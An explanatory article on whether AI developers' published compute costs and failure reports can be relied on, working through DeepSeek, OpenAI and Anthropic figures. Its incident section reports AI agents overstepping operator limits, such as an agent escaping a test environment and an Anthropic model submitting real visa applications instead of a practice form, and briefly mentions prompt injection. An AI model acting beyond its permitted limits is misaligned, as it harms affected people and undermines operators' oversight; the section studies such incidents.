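# Do AI companies publish their failures and compute costs, and can the disclosures be relied on?

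## What a company can disclose, and what makes a disclosure checkable

A few companies build the most capable artificial-intelligence (AI) models, the large programs behind chatbots, coding assistants and, increasingly, agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools with little human supervision. The best known include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They publish some information about the computing power, money or energy used to build and run their models, and about what goes wrong, such as safety tests a model failed or incidents it caused. A few recent AI safety laws and older rules for publicly traded companies require some of these disclosures, but the companies still decide most of what to publish. Most of the information is self-reported, meaning that the company provides it and no outside party has checked the underlying records.

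Self-reported figures may well be true. Ambiguity is a more common problem than false reporting, because "cost" and "incident" can each mean several things. Two accurate figures for the same model can therefore differ by a factor of ten.

### What "compute cost" can mean

Compute is the computing work that goes into building or running a model. Developers state it in arithmetic operations, chip-hours, energy or money. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition, on decimal numbers. Training compute, the work of fitting a model to its data, is measured in total FLOP, not FLOP per second, which is a speed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4o took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A chip-hour is one hour's use of one processor, usually a graphics processor (GPU).

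Each conversion from one unit to another needs an assumption. Converting FLOP to chip-hours depends on utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the job achieved. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 percent for ordinary training on Nvidia's H800 chip. At those rates, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 0.8 to 1.9 million chip-hours. Converting chip-hours to energy requires the power draw of the chip and everything around it. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, multiply what the GPUs draw by about 2.09 to cover the rest of the servers and the overhead of the building. Converting to money also depends on the date, because rental prices change. The cloud firm Nebius raised its list price for Nvidia's H100 chip from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS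 Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, so a customer paying list price would pay 17 percent more for the same run.

The stage of work a figure covers usually matters more than its unit. The final training run is the one that produces the released model. Research compute is all the compute a company uses to develop models, including experiments, failed runs and models it never releases. Inference is running a finished model to answer requests.

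Morrison and colleagues kept separate accounts of these stages for Olmo 3, a family of openly released models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The final runs took 1.49 million GPU-hours. Experiments, failed runs and trials of different settings took another 6.85 million, or 82 percent of the combined total. At $1.50 an hour, the low end of Epoch AI's range for renting an H100, the final runs come to about $2.2 million. At $3, the high end, the final runs and development together come to about $25 million. The laboratory could report either figure as the cost of training Olmo 3, although the second is eleven times the first. Neither figure includes salaries or the 4.9 million hours spent generating training data on a different make of chip. GPU-hours are also a poor guide to FLOP, since in one late stage of training some of the chips sat idle for about three-quarters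 of the time while they waited for others to generate text.

The same gap appears at commercial developers. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. Their figures for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, are 12.3 percent and 22.6 percent. The final runs' share of the FLOP, as opposed to the spending, is probably higher, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run does. Counting the whole development instead of only the final run can also reverse a ranking. Epoch AI says that GPT-5's final run used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model, but that GPT-5's whole development probably used more.

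In company accounts, cost of revenue is what it costs to serve paying customers, which for an AI developer is mostly inference. A purchase commitment is money the company has contracted to pay in future. A headline about a company's "compute spending" may refer to either of these or to the price of building data centres, none of which is the cost of training a model.

### Kinds of failure

If an AI agent moves money out of an account it should not touch, the type of incident depends on the circumstances. It is a failed safety test if the bank is a dummy that the developer built before release to see whether the model would do this. It is a product defect if a customer's agent has permission to pay invoices and misreads an amount. It is misuse if the customer orders the agent to steal, and an attack on the agent if a fraudster hides a command in a web page that the agent reads, which is called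 prompt injection. It is a control incident if nobody gave the agent such an order and it went past the limits its operator set. If a safeguard had caught the transfer at the last moment, it might have been only a near miss.

Three US federal agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defined these last two terms in voluntary guidance on 16 October 2026. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It uses the term "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence". According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the wording comes from an executive order that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", so the term doesn't indicate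 how intelligent a system is.

According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise a policy, control or security measure the operator intended to limit the task or maintain human oversight. The limit may be explicit or implicit. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. A near miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agencies' examples include computer break-ins, unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and the movement of physical machinery.

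Under the October definition, an event can count as an incident even if it affects nobody outside the company, as Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. An earlier scheme was narrower. In *AI Incident Management*, slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed one category for attacks on AI systems and another for misuse and malfunction, but the second included only events that caused harm. An agent that left its test environment and did no damage would have fallen outside both categories, though it can count under the October definition.

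The agencies also distinguish control incidents from cybersecurity incidents, which US statute defines. A cybersecurity incident is identified by its target, a computer system or the information on it, while a control incident is identified by its source, the AI system. One event can be both, as when an agent under test breaks into another company's servers. An event can also be only a control incident. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form but submitted visa applications on the live site.

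An adversary's instruction is still an instruction, so an agent hijacked through prompt injection does not produce a control incident in the agencies' primary sense. Neither does a model with a deliberately built back door. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security firm Mitiga, calls this a blind spot. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the point follows from the definition. A company could truthfully report no control incidents in a year when outsiders repeatedly took over its agents. The word "significant" in the definition also leaves room for judgement.

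### Where the information appears

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is published with a model and covers its tests, risks and safeguards. Customers, safety researchers and journalists read it, and it is the usual place to disclose failed safety tests. It is best read alongside the company's safety framework, the published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Developers write technical reports to explain to other researchers how they built a model, and these are the most likely place to find a compute figure in FLOP or chip-hours. An incident report reconstructs a single event for the people it affected and for other developers who might repeat it. Company blog posts reach the widest audience and have no set format.

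A company that offers its shares to the public issues a prospectus for investors and securities regulators. Denain and Wu call such filings their best source so far on compute spending. Figures also become public without the company intending it. Epoch AI based its breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending on press reports about documents sent to investors that September, and warned that the figures for the last quarter were projections.

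Other reports never become public. Some go to a regulator, either because a law requires them or because the company volunteers them under the October guidance. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes such formal notification from the less formal, continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. A company may also open some of its material to third-party evaluation, in which an outside body runs a test or investigation, usually with access the company grants.

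### Five questions for any disclosure

1. What exactly does the figure or account count?
2. What does it leave out?
3. Does the company give its method?
4. Who outside the company saw the records?
5. What follows for the company if the statement is false?

The Olmo 3 paper does well on some of these and poorly on others. It reports GPU-hours and energy for each stage of named models, but leaves out the energy used to run the models after release. It lists data generation separately because the two kinds of chip are not comparable. The paper describes its method openly enough for a reader to redo part of the calculation. The final runs used 1,947,330 kilowatt-hours of data-centre energy, and multiplying that by the paper's 0.332 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour gives 647 tonnes, which matches the paper's total. This confirms the arithmetic but not the hours or power readings behind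 it, for which the reader has to trust the authors, two of whom belong to the institute that built the models. The efficiency and carbon factors came from outside, from the company that hosts the chips and from its electricity supplier. If the authors made an error, they would have to issue a correction and would lose some standing among their peers.

By contrast, the figures in a prospectus are more likely to be true, because the company is legally liable for them. Investors can sue over a false statement and regulators can act, so the company's lawyers go over every line. But a prospectus may not give the figure the reader wanted, and it may say little about what a figure includes. Denain and Wu note that Z.ai's prospectus gives the fees the company paid to outside suppliers of compute for research but does not separately report spending on hardware it owns.

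Readers need to know how a company searched for failures to interpret the number it reports. Three incidents found in a review of every log for a year are different evidence from three found in a sample checked after a complaint. Near misses are the easiest to leave out, since by definition nobody need have noticed anything. The October guidance asks developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, have humans verify the key facts, and cross-check those facts with models from outside the family under investigation. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, it also recommends independent auditors for the controls and the monitoring. The TechRadar piece suggests another source of evidence in the logs of whatever system the agent acted on, which are kept by someone other than the developer and which the agent could less easily have written.

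### Why companies publish and why they withhold

Customers and governments want reassurance, investors want numbers, and a company may benefit from looking more careful than its rivals. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, add that a public statement gives outsiders a record to test later claims against, and that staff tend to follow safety rules more closely when they expect someone to check. The paper argues for more disclosure, so it could be expected to stress the benefits, but it also describes the drawbacks.

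The first reason to withhold information is competition. Rivals could learn about a new model long before its release from a change in how a company divides its compute. Security is another reason, because a detailed account of safeguards helps people who want to get round them and might help a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Other facts are merely embarrassing, for instance that agents work for long stretches with hardly any human review.

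Legal liability discourages companies from publishing their failures more than it discourages other disclosures. A candid incident report describes what broke, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, and Hoefer observes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same document. In the National Law Review article, a law firm recommends that companies run investigations under their counsel's direction where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege, the right to keep certain communications with lawyers out of court. The absence of a published report is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened.

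Charnock and colleagues think companies can resolve most of these conflicts in practice by publishing a summary and giving the sensitive detail to regulators or to trusted third parties under confidentiality agreements. They concede that companies would still worry about their reputation, since a regulator may dislike what it reads. The public would also get only the summary, where the method and the omissions are hardest to see.

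## Checking a published figure for training compute or training cost

The best-known published cost of training an AI model is $5.576 million, for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek gave the figure in the technical report it released with the model in December 2024. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, and DeepSeek multiplied that by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

Only the hours were measured. The $2 an hour is an assumed market price, though DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster it had set up itself. The same training would cost $4.2 million at $1.50 an hour and $8.4 million at $3, so it makes sense to compare two models by chip-hours first and then apply the same price to both.

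DeepSeek also stated that the figure covers only the "official training" of V3 and excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which developers change one part of a design to see how much it matters. The figure also excludes salaries. The Interconnects newsletter article *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* called the cited numbers "not yet true", then added a correction quoting DeepSeek's list of exclusions. According to the correction, the complaint was mostly about how the public had read the figure.

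### Do the hours fit the model?

An outsider can work out roughly how much computation was needed to train DeepSeek's model and whether the chips could have done it in the stated time, but can't inspect the company's logs.

A language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives the standard estimate:

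training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a small part of the network. About 37 billion parameters work on any one token. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Pre-training, the stage in which the model learns from this mass of text, took 2.664 million of the chip-hours. The remaining 124,000 went on later stages. Dividing the FLOP by the pre-training time gives the average speed of each chip:

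3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2.664 million × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 340 trillion operations a second

That speed has to be less than the chip's rated speed, its theoretical maximum. But the H800 comes in two versions, SXM and the slower PCIe, and both are about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on more precise 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek used a mixture of number formats. The result of the comparison therefore depends on which rating one uses.

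| Rating | Trillion operations a second | Share achieved by V3 |
|---|---|---|
| SXM version, 16-bit | 989 | 35% |
| PCIe version, 8-bit | 1,513 | 23% |
| SXM version, 8-bit | 1,979 | 17% |

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* assumed the PCIe version of the chip and estimated utilisation at 23 percent. DeepSeek's engineers later reported 39 or 44 percent of the 16-bit rating in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), and those figures are consistent only with the SXM version. Readers can learn little from a utilisation figure unless they know which rating it is a percentage of.

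The engineers' 39 percent is also higher than the 35 percent in the table because the standard estimate ignores attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the ones before it. Zhao and colleagues put the total at about 250 billion operations per token, while the standard estimate, six times 37 billion, gives 222 billion. The larger number raises the average speed to about 385 trillion operations a second, which matches the speed they report. Their 44 percent uses a different convention that also counts attention between each token and the ones after it.

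The same paper also reports that the 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, which allows a separate check on the hours. At that pace, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, which is within about 0.1 percent of the original figure. Both numbers come from DeepSeek, so the match shows only that the company's records are consistent with each other.

Comparing V3 with another developer's model helps show whether the speed is realistic. Willison's *DeepSeek v3* compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and took 30.84 million GPU-hours, eleven times as many as V3. Llama also uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, about eleven times as many as V3 uses. The same check on Meta's numbers gives about 330 trillion operations a second per chip, nearly the same as for V3. The gap in GPU-hours, which helped make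 DeepSeek's figure look suspicious, therefore arose because V3 needed less arithmetic, and its chips did not have to work implausibly fast.

Epoch AI found the speed, if anything, unimpressive, and attributed this to the difficulty of moving data between chips. It calculated that sending tokens to the right parts of the network could have taken more than 11 days of a 55-day run if all the traffic had used the slower of the cluster's two kinds of connection. That figure covers only one direction of traffic and one half of each training step. DeepSeek reduced the problem by keeping more traffic on the faster connections and calculating while data was in transit.

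### What the check misses

The check can rule out an impossible claim. If DeepSeek had reported fewer than about 460,000 chip-hours for pre-training, each chip would have had to run faster than its 8-bit rating. But the company could have understated its hours almost sixfold without falling below that limit. Comparing utilisation with other developers' figures gives a narrower range, but that range only shows what is typical.

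The inputs also differ in how well an outsider can verify them. DeepSeek released V3's weights, so anyone can count its parameters. Epoch AI used the model's configuration file to calculate that the specialised sub-networks alone have 653 billion parameters, which fits the stated total of 671 billion. There is no such file for the tokens or the hours. If the true values of both were twice what DeepSeek reported, the calculated speed would be the same.

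The check also can't show which chip DeepSeek used. The H800 has the same computing power as the H100 but slower connections to other chips, so the calculation would give the same result if DeepSeek had used H100s, which US officials at one point suspected it of holding without authorisation. A check on one training run doesn't cover the runs before it.

### R1 and the dispute over DeepSeek's spending

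DeepSeek published a much smaller figure in September 2025, this time for R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper in Nature, put the training cost at $294,000. According to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, the company used 512 H800 chips, and the version of the paper released in January did not contain this information. If DeepSeek again assumed $2 per chip-hour, $294,000 would cover 147,000 chip-hours, or about 12 days on 512 chips.

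However, R1 started from V3, so the $294,000 covers only the extra training. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* attributes the figure to the R1 paper's supplementary material and reports that it is in addition to roughly $6 million for the base model. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that DeepSeek also used A100s, an older type of Nvidia chip, for a smaller prototype during preparation.

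CTV News also quoted a 2023 remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that "foundational model training" had cost "much more" than $100 million. Comparing that with the $294,000 for R1 is misleading, because Altman was talking about building a model from the start. The combined cost of V3 and R1, about $5.9 million, is a closer comparison, although Altman, unlike DeepSeek, didn't explain how his figure was calculated.

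The larger dispute is about DeepSeek's total spending. *DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that the company's servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate. SemiAnalysis believed that DeepSeek shared access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s with High-Flyer, the investment fund it grew out of. Epoch AI, however, found no evidence that DeepSeek had under-reported the cost of V3. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could have connected up to 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000.

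These claims are compatible. A fleet of 20,000 chips running all year supplies about 175 million chip-hours, and V3's training used 1.6 percent of that. The rest could have gone to research, other models, customers' requests and High-Flyer's trading. DeepSeek may also have had clusters other than the one that trained V3. SemiAnalysis's count may well be wrong, since it rests on the firm's own model of who holds which chips, but V3's chip-hours neither confirm nor refute it. It is a mistake to quote $5.6 million as the cost of building a company like DeepSeek or $1.6 billion as the cost of V3.

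Other estimates fall in between. According to The Decoder, outside estimates for the V3 project range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. The range probably reflects differences in what each estimate counts as much as disagreement about the facts.

### When the developer publishes nothing

Outsiders can dispute DeepSeek's figures because DeepSeek published the inputs. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size and training compute, citing competition and safety. Without the parameter count and the number of training tokens, nobody outside OpenAI can run the check above.

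The situation hasn't improved much for closed models, whose weights the developer doesn't release. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on the training compute of closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. Epoch AI maintains a database of such figures, so the data are probably limited because developers have released so little. EU law requires some developers to keep records of training compute, but for regulators, not the public.

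Developers that release their weights are easier to study. Denain and Wu could estimate how much compute MiniMax and Z.ai used for final training runs because most of the two companies' models are public. They still had to use a range for some models whose developers had disclosed too little.

Epoch AI has two ways of estimating a final run. If it has some idea of the number of parameters and tokens, it can multiply them as above. If it knows more about the hardware, it can start from the number of chips and the length of the run. It used the second method for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, relying partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. It estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, that the run lasted 90 to 165 days and that each chip-hour cost $1.50 to $3.

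The midpoints of the three ranges give a cost of about $480 million, the low ends give $130 million, and the high ends give $1.2 billion. The three true values are unlikely to all be at the low end or all at the high end, so Epoch AI draws values at random from each range many times and looks at how the results spread.

Epoch AI's ranges for other OpenAI models are wider. For Sora Turbo, which generates video, the estimates run from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundredfold difference. For the "o-series" of reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed the extra training took between 1 and 30 percent as much compute as training the base model.

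To turn FLOP into money, Denain and Wu use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (rated speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

V3 can be used to test the formula because DeepSeek published its GPU hours. To estimate the cost from parameters and tokens alone, Denain and Wu use the rating of 1,513 trillion FLOP per second for models trained in 8-bit, with utilisation of 15 to 35 percent and a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU hour. Those inputs put pre-training at between $2.6 million and $12 million. DeepSeek's reported hours at $2 each come to $5.3 million, near the middle of that range. So the formula seems good to within a factor of about two when the FLOP are known, which they are not for a closed model.

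R1 was harder to estimate, and the result was less accurate. The extra training was mostly reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers to each question and training reinforces the good ones. Epoch AI estimated the cost in January 2025, eight months before DeepSeek gave a figure. Charts in DeepSeek's paper implied about 8,000 training steps and answers averaging 4,000 tokens. The paper didn't give the other numbers needed, so Epoch AI assumed 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers per question, as in DeepSeek's earlier work. That came to about 2 trillion tokens, 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP and $1 million.

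DeepSeek's eventual figure was less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI had warned that the number of questions per step was its biggest source of uncertainty, and had thought its estimate equally likely to be too high or too low. Even a careful estimate can be off by more than a factor of three when one or two inputs are guesses.

Utilisation is also harder to guess for reinforcement learning, because it involves generating text, which uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training. Denain and Wu's article gives a range of 5 to 20 percent in its main text and 1 to 10 percent in its appendix. For a model trained mostly with reinforcement learning, using the appendix's range instead of the main text's would roughly triple the estimated cost.

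### How much of the research compute the final run takes

The estimate that final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024 depends on several assumptions.

The total comes from press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, plus $1 billion for research compute whose cost it "amortized", or spread, over more than one year. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years, which would put research compute at $2 billion in 2024 and the total at $5 billion. It combined training and research because it does not know how OpenAI separates the two. It estimates that about $500 million of the total went to the final training runs of released models.

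The final runs' share of the total stays small under different assumptions. If OpenAI spread the research cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share about 8 percent. If Epoch AI underestimated the final runs by half, their share would still be under a fifth. It is unknown how the rest of the money divides among experiments, data generation, basic research and unreleased models.

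The figure of 22.6 percent for MiniMax is less certain. About 40 percent of the company's estimated spending on final runs is for one video model, Hailuo 02, and Denain and Wu could only estimate its cost as between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, close to the other two companies' shares. Denain and Wu regard 12 percent as a lower bound because they could not also remove the research behind Hailuo from the total.

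Timing is another source of error. A company pays for research months before the resulting model appears, so Denain and Wu compare spending in one period with models released a quarter later. For Z.ai, they compared spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with models released between October 2024 and September 2025. A large model that fell just outside the window would change the ratio.

Still, the ratios give a rough way to estimate a total from a final-run figure. If V3 took the same share of DeepSeek's research compute as final runs did at these three companies, $5.6 million would imply a total of between $25 million and $58 million. That is probably too low, because DeepSeek released other models in 2024, including V3's predecessor. Three companies are also too few to be confident that a fourth resembles them. A developer following others' discoveries might skip many of the experiments,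 so final runs would make up a larger share of its compute. MiniMax's higher ratio fits that idea, but Z.ai's ratio doesn't.

### Estimating a developer's total compute

Several of the largest developers disclose something about their total computing capacity, even when they disclose nothing about individual models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), released on 9 September, combines such statements with other evidence to estimate the compute of five developers. The estimates cover research, training and inference together, on both owned and rented chips. They are given in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same rated 8-bit speed.

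OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its capacity over time in gigawatts of electrical power: 0.2 at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how to convert these figures into numbers of chips. The method allows for rounding in the published figure, possible errors in OpenAI's count, and a 10 percent chance that the figure covers whole buildings, including cooling, instead of only the computing equipment. After these adjustments, the central estimate is 1.95 gigawatts.

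Epoch AI then has to guess which chips used the power. It assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year resembled what Nvidia had been selling up to six months earlier, which allows time for installation. The mix affects the estimate because newer chips provide more compute per watt. Including its share of the surrounding equipment, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 75 percent more compute. The resulting estimate for the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

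A separate calculation divides OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion by rental prices and gives 1.64 million. Its agreement with the power-based estimate is reassuring because the two methods use mostly different inputs. They agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate is 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

The evidence for the other developers is weaker, and of a different kind in each case.

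| Developer | Main evidence | Median, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own power figures | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | Google's chips, and a guess at DeepMind's share | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | A rival's estimate of its power | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta's chips, and a guess at the lab's share | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
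| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Its known data centres | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI had a stake in how the two companies compared, so Epoch AI widened the error range. Press reports of Anthropic's cloud bill suggest a lower number. They put the bill at $6.8 billion in 2025, or 42 percent of OpenAI's, while the memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. The gap may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. Anthropic's filed accounts, which the next section covers, are a better source on its spending.

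Some of the physical evidence supports the higher number. Epoch AI estimates that an Amazon campus in Indiana, widely reported to have been built for Anthropic, held chips equivalent to about 470,000 H100s at the end of 2025. Anthropic also rents a good deal of additional computing capacity from Amazon and Google at other sites.

For Google DeepMind, the estimate starts with the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned. Epoch AI assumes that 69 percent were running, and then has to judge how many served DeepMind rather than outside customers, advertising and Google's other work. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but that half includes some of DeepMind's own models running for business customers. Epoch AI put DeepMind's overall share at 46 percent, and thinks it could be between 32 and 67 percent.

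Similarly, Meta doesn't publish how it divides its chips between its language models and its systems for recommending posts and advertisements, which run on the same sorts of chips. It did disclose that it trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s and had built a cluster of 100,000 by late 2024. Epoch AI assumed that about half of Meta's chips went to each use, and describes its range around that estimate as "vibe-sy".

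The intervals therefore represent Epoch AI's judgement about its inputs, unlike an opinion poll's margin of error. They are still useful for ranking companies. OpenAI almost certainly had more compute than SpaceXAI at the end of 2025, but whether it had more than Google DeepMind is unclear. The totals also depend on what counts as a company's compute. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on separate chips, and including those could raise OpenAI's figure by up to about 25 percent.

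None of this shows how much compute any particular model took to train. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference, so its research half was around 870,000 H100-equivalents by the end of the year. If OpenAI had used all of that for one 90-day run, at 35 percent of the 16-bit rating, the run would have used about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This upper limit is too high to rule out many estimates for a single run, because it is at least 40 times Epoch AI's highest estimate for GPT-4o and far more than OpenAI could have spared while still doing other research.

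## Reading compute costs in company accounts

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, appeared on 26 October 2026. Until then, outsiders had estimated the company's compute spending from press reports and a rival's memo. The prospectus gave Anthropic's own figures, and the company can be sued if they are false.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. After the public filing, it amended the prospectus on 2 November to add its results for July to September, and on 10 November to add a price range. The shares began trading on 19 November. The sale and a private placement alongside it raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).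 Companies listed in the US have to publish accounts every quarter, so more figures will follow.

### What Anthropic spent

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense, which covers all its uses of compute, was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*. The figure for all of 2025 was $7.33 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*, a Reuters report on a draft of the prospectus. That is fairly close to the $6.8 billion cloud bill for 2025 given in the press reports that Epoch AI used, and part of the difference could be because "compute and infrastructure" may include more than cloud rental.

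The half-year net loss of $80.7 billion is a poor guide to compute costs because about $72.4 billion of it came from convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares) and similar instruments. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* explains that the notes become more valuable as Anthropic does, and that accounting rules record the increase as a loss. The operating loss, which excludes this increase, was $693 million.

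Anthropic records the cost of compute as the capacity becomes available, so the expense reflects the capacity it had more than the capacity it used. This affects a ratio the company highlights, revenue per dollar of compute, which rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic links the rise to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. That capacity also grew, but it did not vary with demand within each period, so revenue grew much faster than the compute expense when demand surged. The ratio can rise this way even if the models do not become cheaper to run.

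### How much went on customers

Anthropic's cost of revenue, mostly the inference it runs for paying customers, was $2.38 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the filing. Tom's Hardware divided that by the $8.95 billion total, also from the filing, and got 27 percent. It reasonably treats this share as a maximum, because cost of revenue may include things other than compute, and removing them would lower the share.

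Part of the remaining $6.57 billion went on free use of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, rather than on research. Tom's Hardware reports that compute appears in all three of the company's main cost lines: cost of revenue, research and development, and sales and marketing. The compute for free users probably falls under sales and marketing. Tom's Hardware estimates it at no more than $640 million and also subtracts that, leaving $5.93 billion, or 66 percent of the total.

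| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Filing |
| Cost of revenue | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Filing |
| Free use, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | Estimate by Tom's Hardware |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | Subtraction, using that estimate |
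| Customers' share, at most | 44% | 27% | Division of two filed figures |
| Training, research and internal share, at least | 51% | 66% | Division, using the estimate |

The article doesn't explain how the $640 million estimate for free use was calculated, but the result doesn't depend heavily on that figure. The last share for 2026 would be 73 percent if free use cost nothing and 59 percent if it cost twice the estimate. Research and internal use would take more than half of the compute in each case.

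The 66 percent includes all the experiments and failed runs, as well as Anthropic staff's own use of Claude, which is inference, so "training" is the wrong label for it. At the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, final training runs took between 9.6 and 22.6 percent of spending on research compute. If the same shares applied to Anthropic's $5.93 billion, final training runs for all its new models together would have cost $570 million to $1.3 billion in six months. That is a rough guess, since the $5.93 billion includes internal use and nobody has shown that Anthropic resembles the other three.

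Cost of revenue also leaves out some of the cost of selling Claude. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude to their cloud customers and keep a fee, which Anthropic counts under sales and marketing. Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after cost of revenue alone, and 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. The 85-cent figure is the right one for estimating the cost of running the models, and the 66-cent figure for judging whether the business is profitable.

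### What the accounts don't show

The filing describes Anthropic's compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose the rule for dividing its cost among them. Suppose some chips answer customers' requests by day and run experiments at night. It might be reasonable to count the whole cost as a cost of serving customers, because the company has to keep the chips ready for them, or to divide the cost by hours of use.

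Anthropic's figure for total compute is more reliable than the split between research and customers, because the split depends on which accounting rule the company chooses. If a different rule moved a tenth of all compute from research to customers, cost of revenue would rise from $2.38 billion to about $3.3 billion, and the 85 cents would fall to 80. Total compute and the operating loss would stay the same. A company about to sell shares has some reason to prefer the rule that makes its product look more profitable, although there is no evidence that Anthropic chose its rule for that purpose.

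The accounts also don't give the cost of any single model. Readers can't use them to check a claim about what a particular version of Claude cost to train, except to rule out a figure larger than the research total.

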